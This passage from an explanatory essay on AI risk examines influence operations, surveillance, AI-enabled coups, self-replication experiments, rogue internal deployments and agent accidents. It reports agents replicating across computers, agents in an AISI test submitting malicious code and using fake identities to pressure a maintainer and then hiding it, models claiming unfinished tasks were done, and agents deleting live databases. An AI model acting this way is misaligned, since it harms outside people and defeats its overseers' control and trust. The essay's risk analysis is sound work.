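Real influence operations have had the same problem. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter, mostly by hand. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which is harder to measure.

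When OpenAI first exposed covert operations that used its models, it said the operations had produced more content with fewer errors but had not reached large audiences, as Michigan Public (2024) reported. Some of the few real people who responded called the posts fake. OpenAI's lead investigator said the operators still struggled with "how to get people to fall for it".

The operations disclosed in 2026 used AI to help with routine work. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably from China. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) says such accounts used ChatGPT to write posts, format lists of usernames and polish work reports. In August, OpenAI banned accounts from Russia that were promoting a self-described community of experts, according to its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*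 (2026). People set the aims in these cases and could correct the AI's mistakes. But AI companies can disclose only what they detect on their own services, so an operation that used an open-weight model and attracted little attention might not appear in their reports.

Schroeder and colleagues, in a January 2026 article in *Science*, instead expect "malicious AI swarms", groups of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities over time, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to how people respond, work across platforms and need little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of these personas. Because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, a swarm could sway them by creating the appearance of a majority, even without good arguments. It could also spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until postponing an election seemed reasonable.

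This is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms and governments respond. The field experiment gives a reason to doubt the forecast, because covert messages had little effect even on people who received them. But the experiment is only a partial test, because a private chatbot can't make an opinion look popular the way thousands of accounts can.

Unreliability also affects a swarm more than a chatbot, because a swarm has to stay hidden. In an invented example, a swarm has 1,000 accounts, each with a 1% chance a week of making a mistake that exposes it, so about ten are exposed each week. If each exposure had a 5% chance of leading investigators to the rest, the swarm would have only about a 13% chance of surviving four weeks. But the operator could start another swarm, and even an exposed one may add to the general distrust. A swarm also might not need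 to last long. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could harass journalists, dissidents and politicians until they withdrew from public life, which requires volume and persistence but not persuasion.

### Surveillance with a flawed tool

A government that wants to find its critics may be able to collect nearly everyone's messages, but it can't employ enough people to read them. AI can read all of them and pass a small share to human officers.

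Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 10,000 are organising against the government. An AI system flags 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces about 509,000 names, and fewer than one in 50 is an organiser. This tool would be useless to a fair legal system, but it would cut the number of people a secret police force has to investigate by about 99%. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first system's, it would leave about 13,000 names, 8,100 of them organisers.

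In practice the mistakes would overlap, and organisers would learn to avoid suspicious words. But a government that doesn't mind punishing innocent people can tolerate many errors. False accusations may help it, because people who can't tell what will get them into trouble tend to say less. Unreliability therefore protects less against repression than against a coup, which has to succeed on a particular day.

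Some states are already using AI in this way, or trying to. A person connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations at home and abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI concluded from the status reports and other evidence that there was a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. The tactics included using thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents to social media companies, according to MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026). This tactic can silence a dissident even if most of the complaints fail.

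State surveillance was also among the operations that Anthropic shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Those operations, which also involved cyberattacks and weapons software, had links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. They are good evidence that states want AI for repression, but weak evidence of how much it has helped them, because a state with its own models has no need to let an American company see its requests.

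### How an AI-enabled coup would work

Surveillance helps rulers keep power more directly than it helps anyone seize it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize and keep power. Davidson and his colleagues consider leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try, and think a coup could happen in established democracies.

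Their argument begins with the fact that even dictators need other people. Soldiers have to follow orders and civil servants have to carry out policies, so a leader whom too many of them refuse to obey will fall. AI could remove this constraint if it could do their jobs. Davidson and colleagues then identify three ways in which it could make a coup easier:

1. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
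2. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems during development, so that organisations which seemed independent would be relying on systems that served one person.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to superhuman abilities in planning, weapons development, persuasion and cyberattack.

In an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson discusses three ways people could seize power. Conspirators could turn existing armed forces against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

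The report is mainly about AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Its argument changes considerably if AI agents are unreliable.

**Replacing soldiers and officials** is much harder if AI agents are unreliable. Plotters may get only one attempt at a coup, and their AI-controlled forces would have to tell allies from enemies and cope with sabotage while under attack. Building a private army in secret is harder still, since it adds years of design and manufacturing. A reckless leader might accept many accidental deaths, but not weapons that stop working or attack the leader's own side. A government could automate offices more gradually because it can correct errors such as a wrong tax bill, but it would need to keep many of the staff who know how to do so.

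**Hidden loyalties** could be harder to act on in some forms when agents are unreliable, but harder to detect in others. A system that had to conceal its loyalty through years of tests, recognise the right moment and then carry out a complicated plan would need to complete the kind of chain of steps at which unreliable agents fail. Slightly biased advice is easier to arrange, but the field experiment suggests that it would change few minds and might attract notice. Hidden flaws in software are more worrying, because if agents often leave flaws by accident, investigators may have trouble recognising a deliberate one.

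The risk from **exclusive access** depends least on reliable agents, at least in cybersecurity. AI is already superhuman at finding some kinds of software flaw, and the leading companies keep their strongest models to themselves or share them only with selected partners. An official with sole access to such a model could have skilled staff use it to break into opponents' communications. Sole access would give the official less of an advantage in persuasion, because small open models do well at it.

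The elected leader's route to seizing power therefore remains the most feasible with unreliable AI. It consists largely of tasks that AI can do under supervision, such as drafting decrees, monitoring critics and working out which judges or officials are likely to object. The leader already has a budget, legal authority and a staff to check the results. The process can take years, so a failed attempt needn't end it. It also needs no further advance in AI. However, AI would be only one of several causes, and perhaps not the main one, since elected leaders have dismantled democracies without it.

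### Whether people would still refuse

As long as agents are unreliable, a would-be dictator needs people to command troops, check the AI's work and keep public services running. Any of them can refuse, leak the plan or do the job badly on purpose. This is the best reason to think a sudden AI-enabled coup is unlikely for now. Kulveit and colleagues made a similar point about the gradual loss of human influence.

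The protection depends on how many people have to cooperate, and AI can reduce that number without replacing everyone. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of exposing it. Someone will almost certainly expose it. If AI does enough of the work that only 50 people are needed, the chance of exposure falls to about 39%. If the leader can also use surveillance to choose 50 people who each have only a 0.1% chance of exposing it, the chance falls to about 5%. This example works even if the agents need constant checking. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, a few people supervised an error-prone model in much this way.

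Those figures apply to the secret planning of a coup. Once the coup begins, its leaders need many more people to obey, including some they haven't screened. A soldier who sees others refuse is more likely to refuse too, so refusal can spread and quickly bring down a government. But a soldier who thinks everyone else is loyal may obey orders that most of the unit privately opposes. Surveillance and fake public support are dangerous partly because they hide how many people are willing to resist.

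AI models sometimes refuse too. In the same case in which ChatGPT received the status reports, it declined to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. Such refusals give some protection against officials who rely on a commercial model, but a government can use an open-weight model or pressure a company to remove the restrictions.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share the most capable ones with several institutions, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. These measures would matter most if AI became dependable enough to replace soldiers and officials, and governments have some time to prepare. Limits on surveillance are more urgent because the tools already work well enough for a government that doesn't mind accusing innocent people.

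## Whether AI systems could replicate or take over without dependable agents

A would-be dictator can supply the planning and judgement that AI agents lack, but an AI system seeking power for itself may have no person to supply them. It might attempt a takeover, which means gaining lasting control over people against their will. It might also attempt autonomous replication, which means copying itself to new computers and keeping the copies running without human help. Replication alone would not be a catastrophe, but it could make a misaligned system much harder to shut down.

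### What a takeover would require

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the kind of AI system that could take power from people. It would have three properties:

1. Advanced capability. It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research, political strategy or persuasion, and can do them almost entirely without people.
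2. Agentic planning. It makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
3. Strategic awareness. Its model of the world is good enough to predict what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. For example, it could work out about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off.

Carlsmith focuses on power because power helps with almost any objective. A power-seeking AI system would resist people's efforts to correct it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. He finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice and correct a faulty system in time if it didn't seek power.

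Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe needs several further steps. People must have strong reasons to build such systems, and must find it much harder to make safe ones than ones that merely look acceptable. Some of the systems must then seek power in very damaging ways, and succeed on a scale that permanently disempowers nearly everyone. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to above 10%.

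Carlsmith doesn't list reliability as a condition, but the first two properties depend on it. An agent that often fails partway through tasks needs people to complete them, and it may make plans it can't carry out. Current models are superhuman at finding some software flaws, and they can explain why more computing power would be useful. They fall furthest short in carrying out long plans.

A takeover also looks especially hard for an unreliable agent. It would require a long chain of steps, and the system would have to hide until it was too strong to stop. Its opponents would also respond. A suspicious company could cut off the system's access or retrain it, so a step that worked once might not work again.

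But a takeover wouldn't have to rely on one agent. Carlsmith allows for a system made up of many smaller ones, and thousands of copies could check one another's work until the group was far more dependable than any single copy. This would work well for writing software, which the copies could test, but much less well for judging whether an engineer had become suspicious, because the copies might not discover a mistake until the engineer shut them down. Copies of one model would also tend to misjudge the engineer in the same way.

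### Replication in 2025

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR described a similar danger in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. This also seems to require long error-free work, because an agent has to complete several different jobs in order, then keep its copies running while people look for them.

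The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a set of tests for these jobs in 2025. AISI's *RepliBench* divides replication into four abilities:

- obtaining the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a copy needs to run
- obtaining money or computing power
- installing the model on new computers
- keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods.

AISI tested seven models on 20 kinds of task. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of them, and on nine when given the hardest versions. Models were good at renting computers through ordinary websites and at handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at the kind of identity check that banks use, and they struggled to get model weights past realistic security or to set up copies that would keep running.

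Allowing ten attempts is generous, because an agent that succeeds only 7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. On the same assumption, an agent with an even chance at each of the four abilities would manage all four only about 6% of the time. AISI tested the abilities separately and was careful about what the results could prove. A model that fails some of the tests probably can't replicate, but one that passes them all might still fail to replicate from start to finish.

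The scores may have understated what the models could do, because some models claimed to have completed tasks when they had taken no action, and others identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue. Even so, RepliBench was good evidence that models in early 2025 had many of the skills needed for replication but no credible way to combine them.

### Palisade's self-copying experiment

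In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the security lab Palisade Research tested several steps of self-replication together. An agent had to break into another computer, install a language model there and get the new copy to answer questions.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
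| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, so its success rate falls to 15% if refusals count as failures. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves, because they have no access to their own weights. The 81% therefore measures skill at breaking in and setting up a model, not whether a model could escape from the company that made it.

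The Claude models improved mostly at fairly ordinary work. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target computer in all 36 runs but moved the model's weights there in only eight. Newer models were much better at moving large files and starting the copied model, long and fiddly jobs that unreliable agents tend to get wrong.

Open-weight models could copy themselves. A small one, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of its runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, without help after the first instruction. The researchers then stopped it.

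The conditions were very favourable to the agent. The researchers told it which computer to attack, and each target had one simple flaw they had planted, no layers of defence, and chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world is probably finding computers that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, which they didn't test. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can now do the copying, but we can infer little from it about how far they would get on the open internet.

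### Why spreading tolerates failure

A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target, but its copies succeeded in only 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If each copy made a single attempt, all three attacks would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. However, a real copy could attack many computers and could spread even if only some of those attempts worked.

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with a reproduction number, the average number of people whom each patient infects. The same idea applies to a program that copies itself. If each copy makes *n* attempts before somebody shuts it down, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the reproduction number is

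*R* = *n* × *p*.

The number of copies tends to grow when *R* is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. For that number to grow, each copy has to make at least 17 attempts at a success rate of 6%, but only two at 81%.

Suppose each copy makes 30 attempts to replicate and succeeds at 5% of them, so that *R* is 1.5. After ten generations, one copy becomes about 58 on average, even though 95% of attempts fail. If there is only one copy at the start, its line still has about a 40% chance of dying out early. Launching ten copies at once reduces that chance to about one in 10,000.

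Some experimental evidence supports this. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an AI-driven worm, a self-spreading program, in an isolated test network. Each agent's attempts to break in were unreliable, but the worm still spread because surviving copies could keep returning to difficult targets until an attempt succeeded.

Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as the ones in its experiment. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulation produced 13,000 copies of a model within 12 hours, which means the number doubled about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit. If only 1,000 suitable computers existed, growth at that rate would use them all in about nine hours and then stop.

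Suitable computers may also be too rare for the number of copies to start growing. If one computer in 1,000 had the right chips and was as poorly secured as Palisade's targets, a copy that succeeded on 81% of those would have to try more than 1,200 computers, on average, to make one new copy, and each attempt could alert somebody.

### Lasting against countermeasures

Defenders can reduce both numbers in the formula by finding copies sooner, so that each makes fewer attempts, and by fixing flaws, which lowers the success rate. In the example with 30 attempts, shutting copies down twice as fast would halve *R* to 0.75. An outbreak that began with one copy would then reach about four copies in total, on average, before it ended. Defenders would only have to catch enough copies quickly to keep *R* below 1, not all of them.

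Countermeasures can also affect many copies at once. If all the copies depend on one flaw, fixing it stops them from spreading further. An AI worm could look for a different flaw, which an ordinary worm can't do, but copies of one model would tend to have the same weaknesses. Each copy also needs a lot of storage and expensive chips. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and the owner of the chips may well notice that somebody else is using them.

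An AI system could spread widely among badly defended computers before people reacted. Air and colleagues say each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intrusion. Lasting for months after people reacted would be much harder, because the system would have to stay hidden, keep finding new flaws to exploit and replace the computers it lost.

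A person could spread a self-replicating AI program more easily than the program could spread on its own, because the person could choose the targets, repair the program after each setback and release it again. A rogue version of a leading closed model would first have to obtain its own weights from the company, then find much more powerful hardware than a small model needs. Small open-weight models don't have these problems, but they are less capable, so the models that can copy themselves most easily are among those least able to do anything dangerous afterwards.

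In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about AI systems spreading on their own initiative. An expert named O'Reilly points out in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that malware has copied itself between computers for decades. O'Reilly didn't know of anyone who had done this outside a laboratory with a language model that runs on the infected computer.

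AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic no longer includes it in the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't affect whether the company can release a model. The change is defensible if replication matters only when a model can also do serious harm, but it would be a mistake if the companies were relying on the low success rates of 2025.

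### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An AI agent working inside an AI company can find powerful chips without breaking into anything. It could try to start a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and told METR how they used and supervised the models. METR asked whether the agents had the means and motive to start a rogue deployment and the opportunity to succeed.

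METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The agents had roughly the weaknesses one would expect from how developers train them. They could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. They also needed to reason in readable text to solve hard problems, which gave people a chance to notice a plan.

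The evidence about motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or make it look finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case of an agent taking an egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that starts extra copies to finish a task on time might create a rogue deployment, but it would have little reason to defend the copies once the task was over.

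METR had unusually extensive access for its assessment but depended on the companies' goodwill. A company could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant. More importantly, the finding applies to models from February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

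A later review suggests that limited ability was still the main protection in the summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk as low in August, and its first supporting claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR's best guess was that the rating was right (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

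The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it isn't an independent measurement of the models. But if their reasoning is right, the risk will grow as the models improve, unless safeguards or alignment improve at least as fast.

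### The July 2026 incident

An agent can do harm without surviving for months. In July 2026, AISI was testing whether AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

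In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on people being alert.

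AISI had made this more likely by giving the agents internet access and switching off safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also broke out of the intended limits in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, and they seem to have done so to complete the task.

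Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The rate is too high to dismiss as a fluke, but it comes from one unusual test and is weak evidence of how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use.

It was unclear whether the agent knew that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the situation in a simulation, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

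*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated.

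Such conduct seems to be rare outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a mistake had connected a test to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from testing and training, and found nothing else as severe. This is reassuring, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how often agents behave this way, because most of those agents probably had no opportunity to attack anyone real. The search could also have missed incidents, since an earlier one missed one of these four.

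The AISI incident weakens one part of the argument that unreliable agents can't carry out long plans. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. A series of short runs can therefore continue a project that no single agent could finish, if each agent leaves enough for the next. These agents didn't need a shared goal of their own because they had all been assigned the same challenge.

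The agents in this incident were also bad at staying hidden. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier, which is long enough for an agent to do considerable harm if its first attempt works.

### Which dangers are closed and which are delayed

AI systems acting alone cannot take over while they are unreliable at strategy and concealment, because they can't retry after a failure that leads people to shut the whole effort down. The same reason mostly rules out replication that survives a determined effort to stop it. Both dangers would return if agents became dependable even when opponents were trying to stop them.

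An unreliable agent could already attack somebody during a single task, start a small rogue deployment or spread among neglected computers. These smaller dangers would be more likely to become catastrophes if people helped. An AI system could recruit people to supply the judgement it lacks, but it would need to judge well whom to trust.

Unreliable agents can still help build dependable successors. AI researchers can choose the research direction, let agents write code and run experiments, and discard the failures. Most failed experiments waste only computing time and alert nobody. Unreliability that prevents a takeover would therefore do much less to prevent the research that makes a takeover possible.

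The automation of AI research may already be under way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such automation.

Agents' time horizons have grown rapidly on tasks with clear measures of success. Stealth and strategic judgement are harder to practise and score, so they may improve more slowly. AI might therefore automate much of AI research before it could carry out a takeover.

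Companies would then have some warning, but perhaps not much, because an AI system that could do most of the research might soon help produce one that was also good at strategy and concealment. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of rogue deployments in late 2026. If it finds that agents could hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, the delay will be nearly over.

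## Whether errors by deployed agents could cause a catastrophe

An agent too unreliable to take over a company's computers on purpose can still wreck them by mistake, and its unreliability makes such accidents more likely. Most errors do little damage. Whether one does a lot depends largely on the system the agent is working in.

### How a small error becomes a large one

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained how small failures can lead to a major accident in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, which grew out of his work on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. He called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow, and tightly coupled if a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can stop it. Something always fails in a large system, and if the system is both complex and tightly coupled, a few small failures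 can occasionally combine to bring down the whole system.

In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) reserves the term "normal accident" for accidents that happen even though everyone tried hard to be safe. He excludes Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he blames on bad management. He recommends building systems from modules that can fail separately. If that is impossible and a failure could be catastrophic, he thinks people should consider doing without the system.

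The collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 shows how fast an error can grow. On 1 August, its software made 45 minutes of unintended trades that eventually cost the firm more than $460 million. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2013), traced the loss to two mistakes. In 2005, Knight moved a piece of code and broke an unused function that it had left in place. In late July 2012, it installed new code incorrectly, and some orders then triggered the broken function, which could not detect when an order was complete. The software sent more than 4 million orders to the market while processing 212.

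Knight could have prevented this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. The firm also had no control that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*.

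By Perrow's definition, this was closer to a management failure than a normal accident, since high speed and a missing check were enough to cause it. The damage was mostly limited to one firm because other firms weren't running the same faulty code.

AI agents can make a system both more complex and more tightly coupled. Ordinary software follows steps that somebody wrote, while an agent may choose steps nobody planned for and carry them out faster than a supervisor can read them. Using the same model everywhere also removes some of the separation between modules. Suppose 1,000 towns use agents to run their water treatment, and each agent makes a serious error on one day in 100. If the errors are independent, about ten towns have a problem on a typical day, and almost never more than 30. If the same unusual input confuses every copy of the model, all 1,000 towns have a problem on the same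 day, once every 100 days on average. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but neighbouring towns can send clean water to ten towns and not to 1,000.

### Agent failures so far

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases. In 242 of them, the AI system took the lead while people only assigned the task, approved proposals or watched. Some of these harmed people who had never used the system, and some involved irreversible actions.

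*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) catalogues 487 events, most of them attacks or security flaws. Of these, 92 involved no attacker, and 87 of those 92 harmed somebody. Only 38 of the 92 involved an action by a generative AI system, such as a language model. Neither collection can show how often agents fail, because neither records how many times agents worked properly. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

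The best-known accidents mostly involve deleted data:

| Case | What the agent did | Extent of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database despite a freeze on all changes | One company's data |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted and rebuilt part of a working system | One cost-tracking service in one region of China, for about 13 hours |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live database and its backups | Customers of one software company, for more than 30 hours |
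| Swedish television, October 2026 | Reportedly deleted the final cut of a reality show's new season | One programme |

The facts of the Kiro case are in dispute. Wang and colleagues say the agent inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes. Amazon blamed user error and badly configured access controls, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since the agent could do only what its access allowed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* (2026) reports that Amazon has since required a second person to review such access.

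PocketOS, which supplies software to rental businesses, lost its database in nine seconds after an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 misinterpreted a routine task (OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026)). A single command deleted both the database and the backups, so the backups were not a separate module in Perrow's sense. The company eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The loss in the Swedish case was smaller still (Landymore's *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (2026)).

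None of these cases comes close to a catastrophe. An ordinary equipment fault did far more damage in November 2026, when a problem with one router in Arkansas disrupted aircraft communications and radar data across the United States. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. Nobody has blamed an AI agent for the fault. This suggests that the size of an accident depends mostly on what the faulty part is connected to. Agents have done little damage so far partly because few of them control anything that millions of people depend on.

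In one case collected by Wang and colleagues, an agent from the coding company Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have kept out, and the error ended up in more than 170 apps. Each app was small, but the case is more worrying than its immediate harm suggests because the error reached many separate owners before anyone noticed.

### Military and nuclear decisions

Errors could do the most damage in military use, because weapons are built to cause harm and a mistake may provoke a response. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq mistook two friendly aircraft for threats and shot them down, killing three people. The batteries were heavily automated, and their crews had very little time to check the system's output.

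Researchers have used simulated crises to study how language models might behave as advisers or commanders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run eight fictional countries for 14 turns. In each simulation, the same model controlled every country and chose from actions ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested tended to escalate, in ways that were hard to predict. They often built up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

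That experiment had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them considerably. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had newer models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model ever gave way to its opponent, even under severe pressure, and at most the models reduced the level of violence.

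These experiments are good evidence that nobody should let a language model command a war, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a war is. A model may choose whatever would happen next in a story about the crisis, and it loses nothing if a war starts. Fixed lists of actions and short games also leave out most of what slows real crises down, such as allies, advisers and doubts about the facts. More importantly, no government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

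The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that they would keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision itself. These statements matter, but other governments can't easily verify that a country is following them. The statement by Biden and Xi also doesn't cover the information that reaches the person who decides.

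An unreliable AI system could do the most harm through the information it gives people who must judge whether an attack is real. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would probably have involved many more missiles. An AI system that summarised the evidence confidently but left out the number of missiles might have made his judgement harder.

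More false alarms would also give officers more chances to mistake one for a real attack. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm every ten years and officers have a 99% chance of recognising it. The risk that they fail to recognise a false alarm is then 1% per decade. If AI analysis produced one every month and the officers stayed as careful, the risk would be 70% per decade. In practice they would probably start to distrust the system, which would make them less likely to believe a false alarm but more likely to miss a real attack.

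### Power, other vital services and finance

An electricity grid fits Perrow's description well because its parts are connected and a failure can spread within minutes. In 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so operators didn't realise power lines were failing. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity, but most had it back within a few days. An agent that hid or misread warnings could contribute to a similar blackout.

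A lasting loss of power is much less likely. Grids have protective equipment that disconnects lines automatically, whatever the control software does, and repair crews can work without an agent. A lasting loss becomes more likely if operators forget how to run the grid by hand, or if the same fault affects the communications that repair crews need. Many small failures could also weaken a society's ability to recover, as in Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk.

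Financial systems move faster than power grids, but their losses are easier to reverse. Exchanges can halt trading, and governments can lend to banks. Many trading agents built on the same model could still sell at once for the same bad reason. Perrow argues that tight coupling let failures spread in the 2008 financial crisis, but that people had seen the danger coming and ignored it because the profits were so high. A financial crash could cause great hardship without being a catastrophe in itself, and the worst outcomes would probably depend on how governments responded.

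### The Hot Mess paper

These examples involve errors rather than hostile intentions. Some researchers think even very capable AI systems will mostly fail this way. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that people who fear a superintelligence with the wrong goal usually assume it would pursue that goal consistently. He observed that humans are intelligent but often "a hot mess" of conflicting and self-defeating behaviour.

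Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this idea by dividing models' errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same when a model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes from run to run:

error = bias² + variance.

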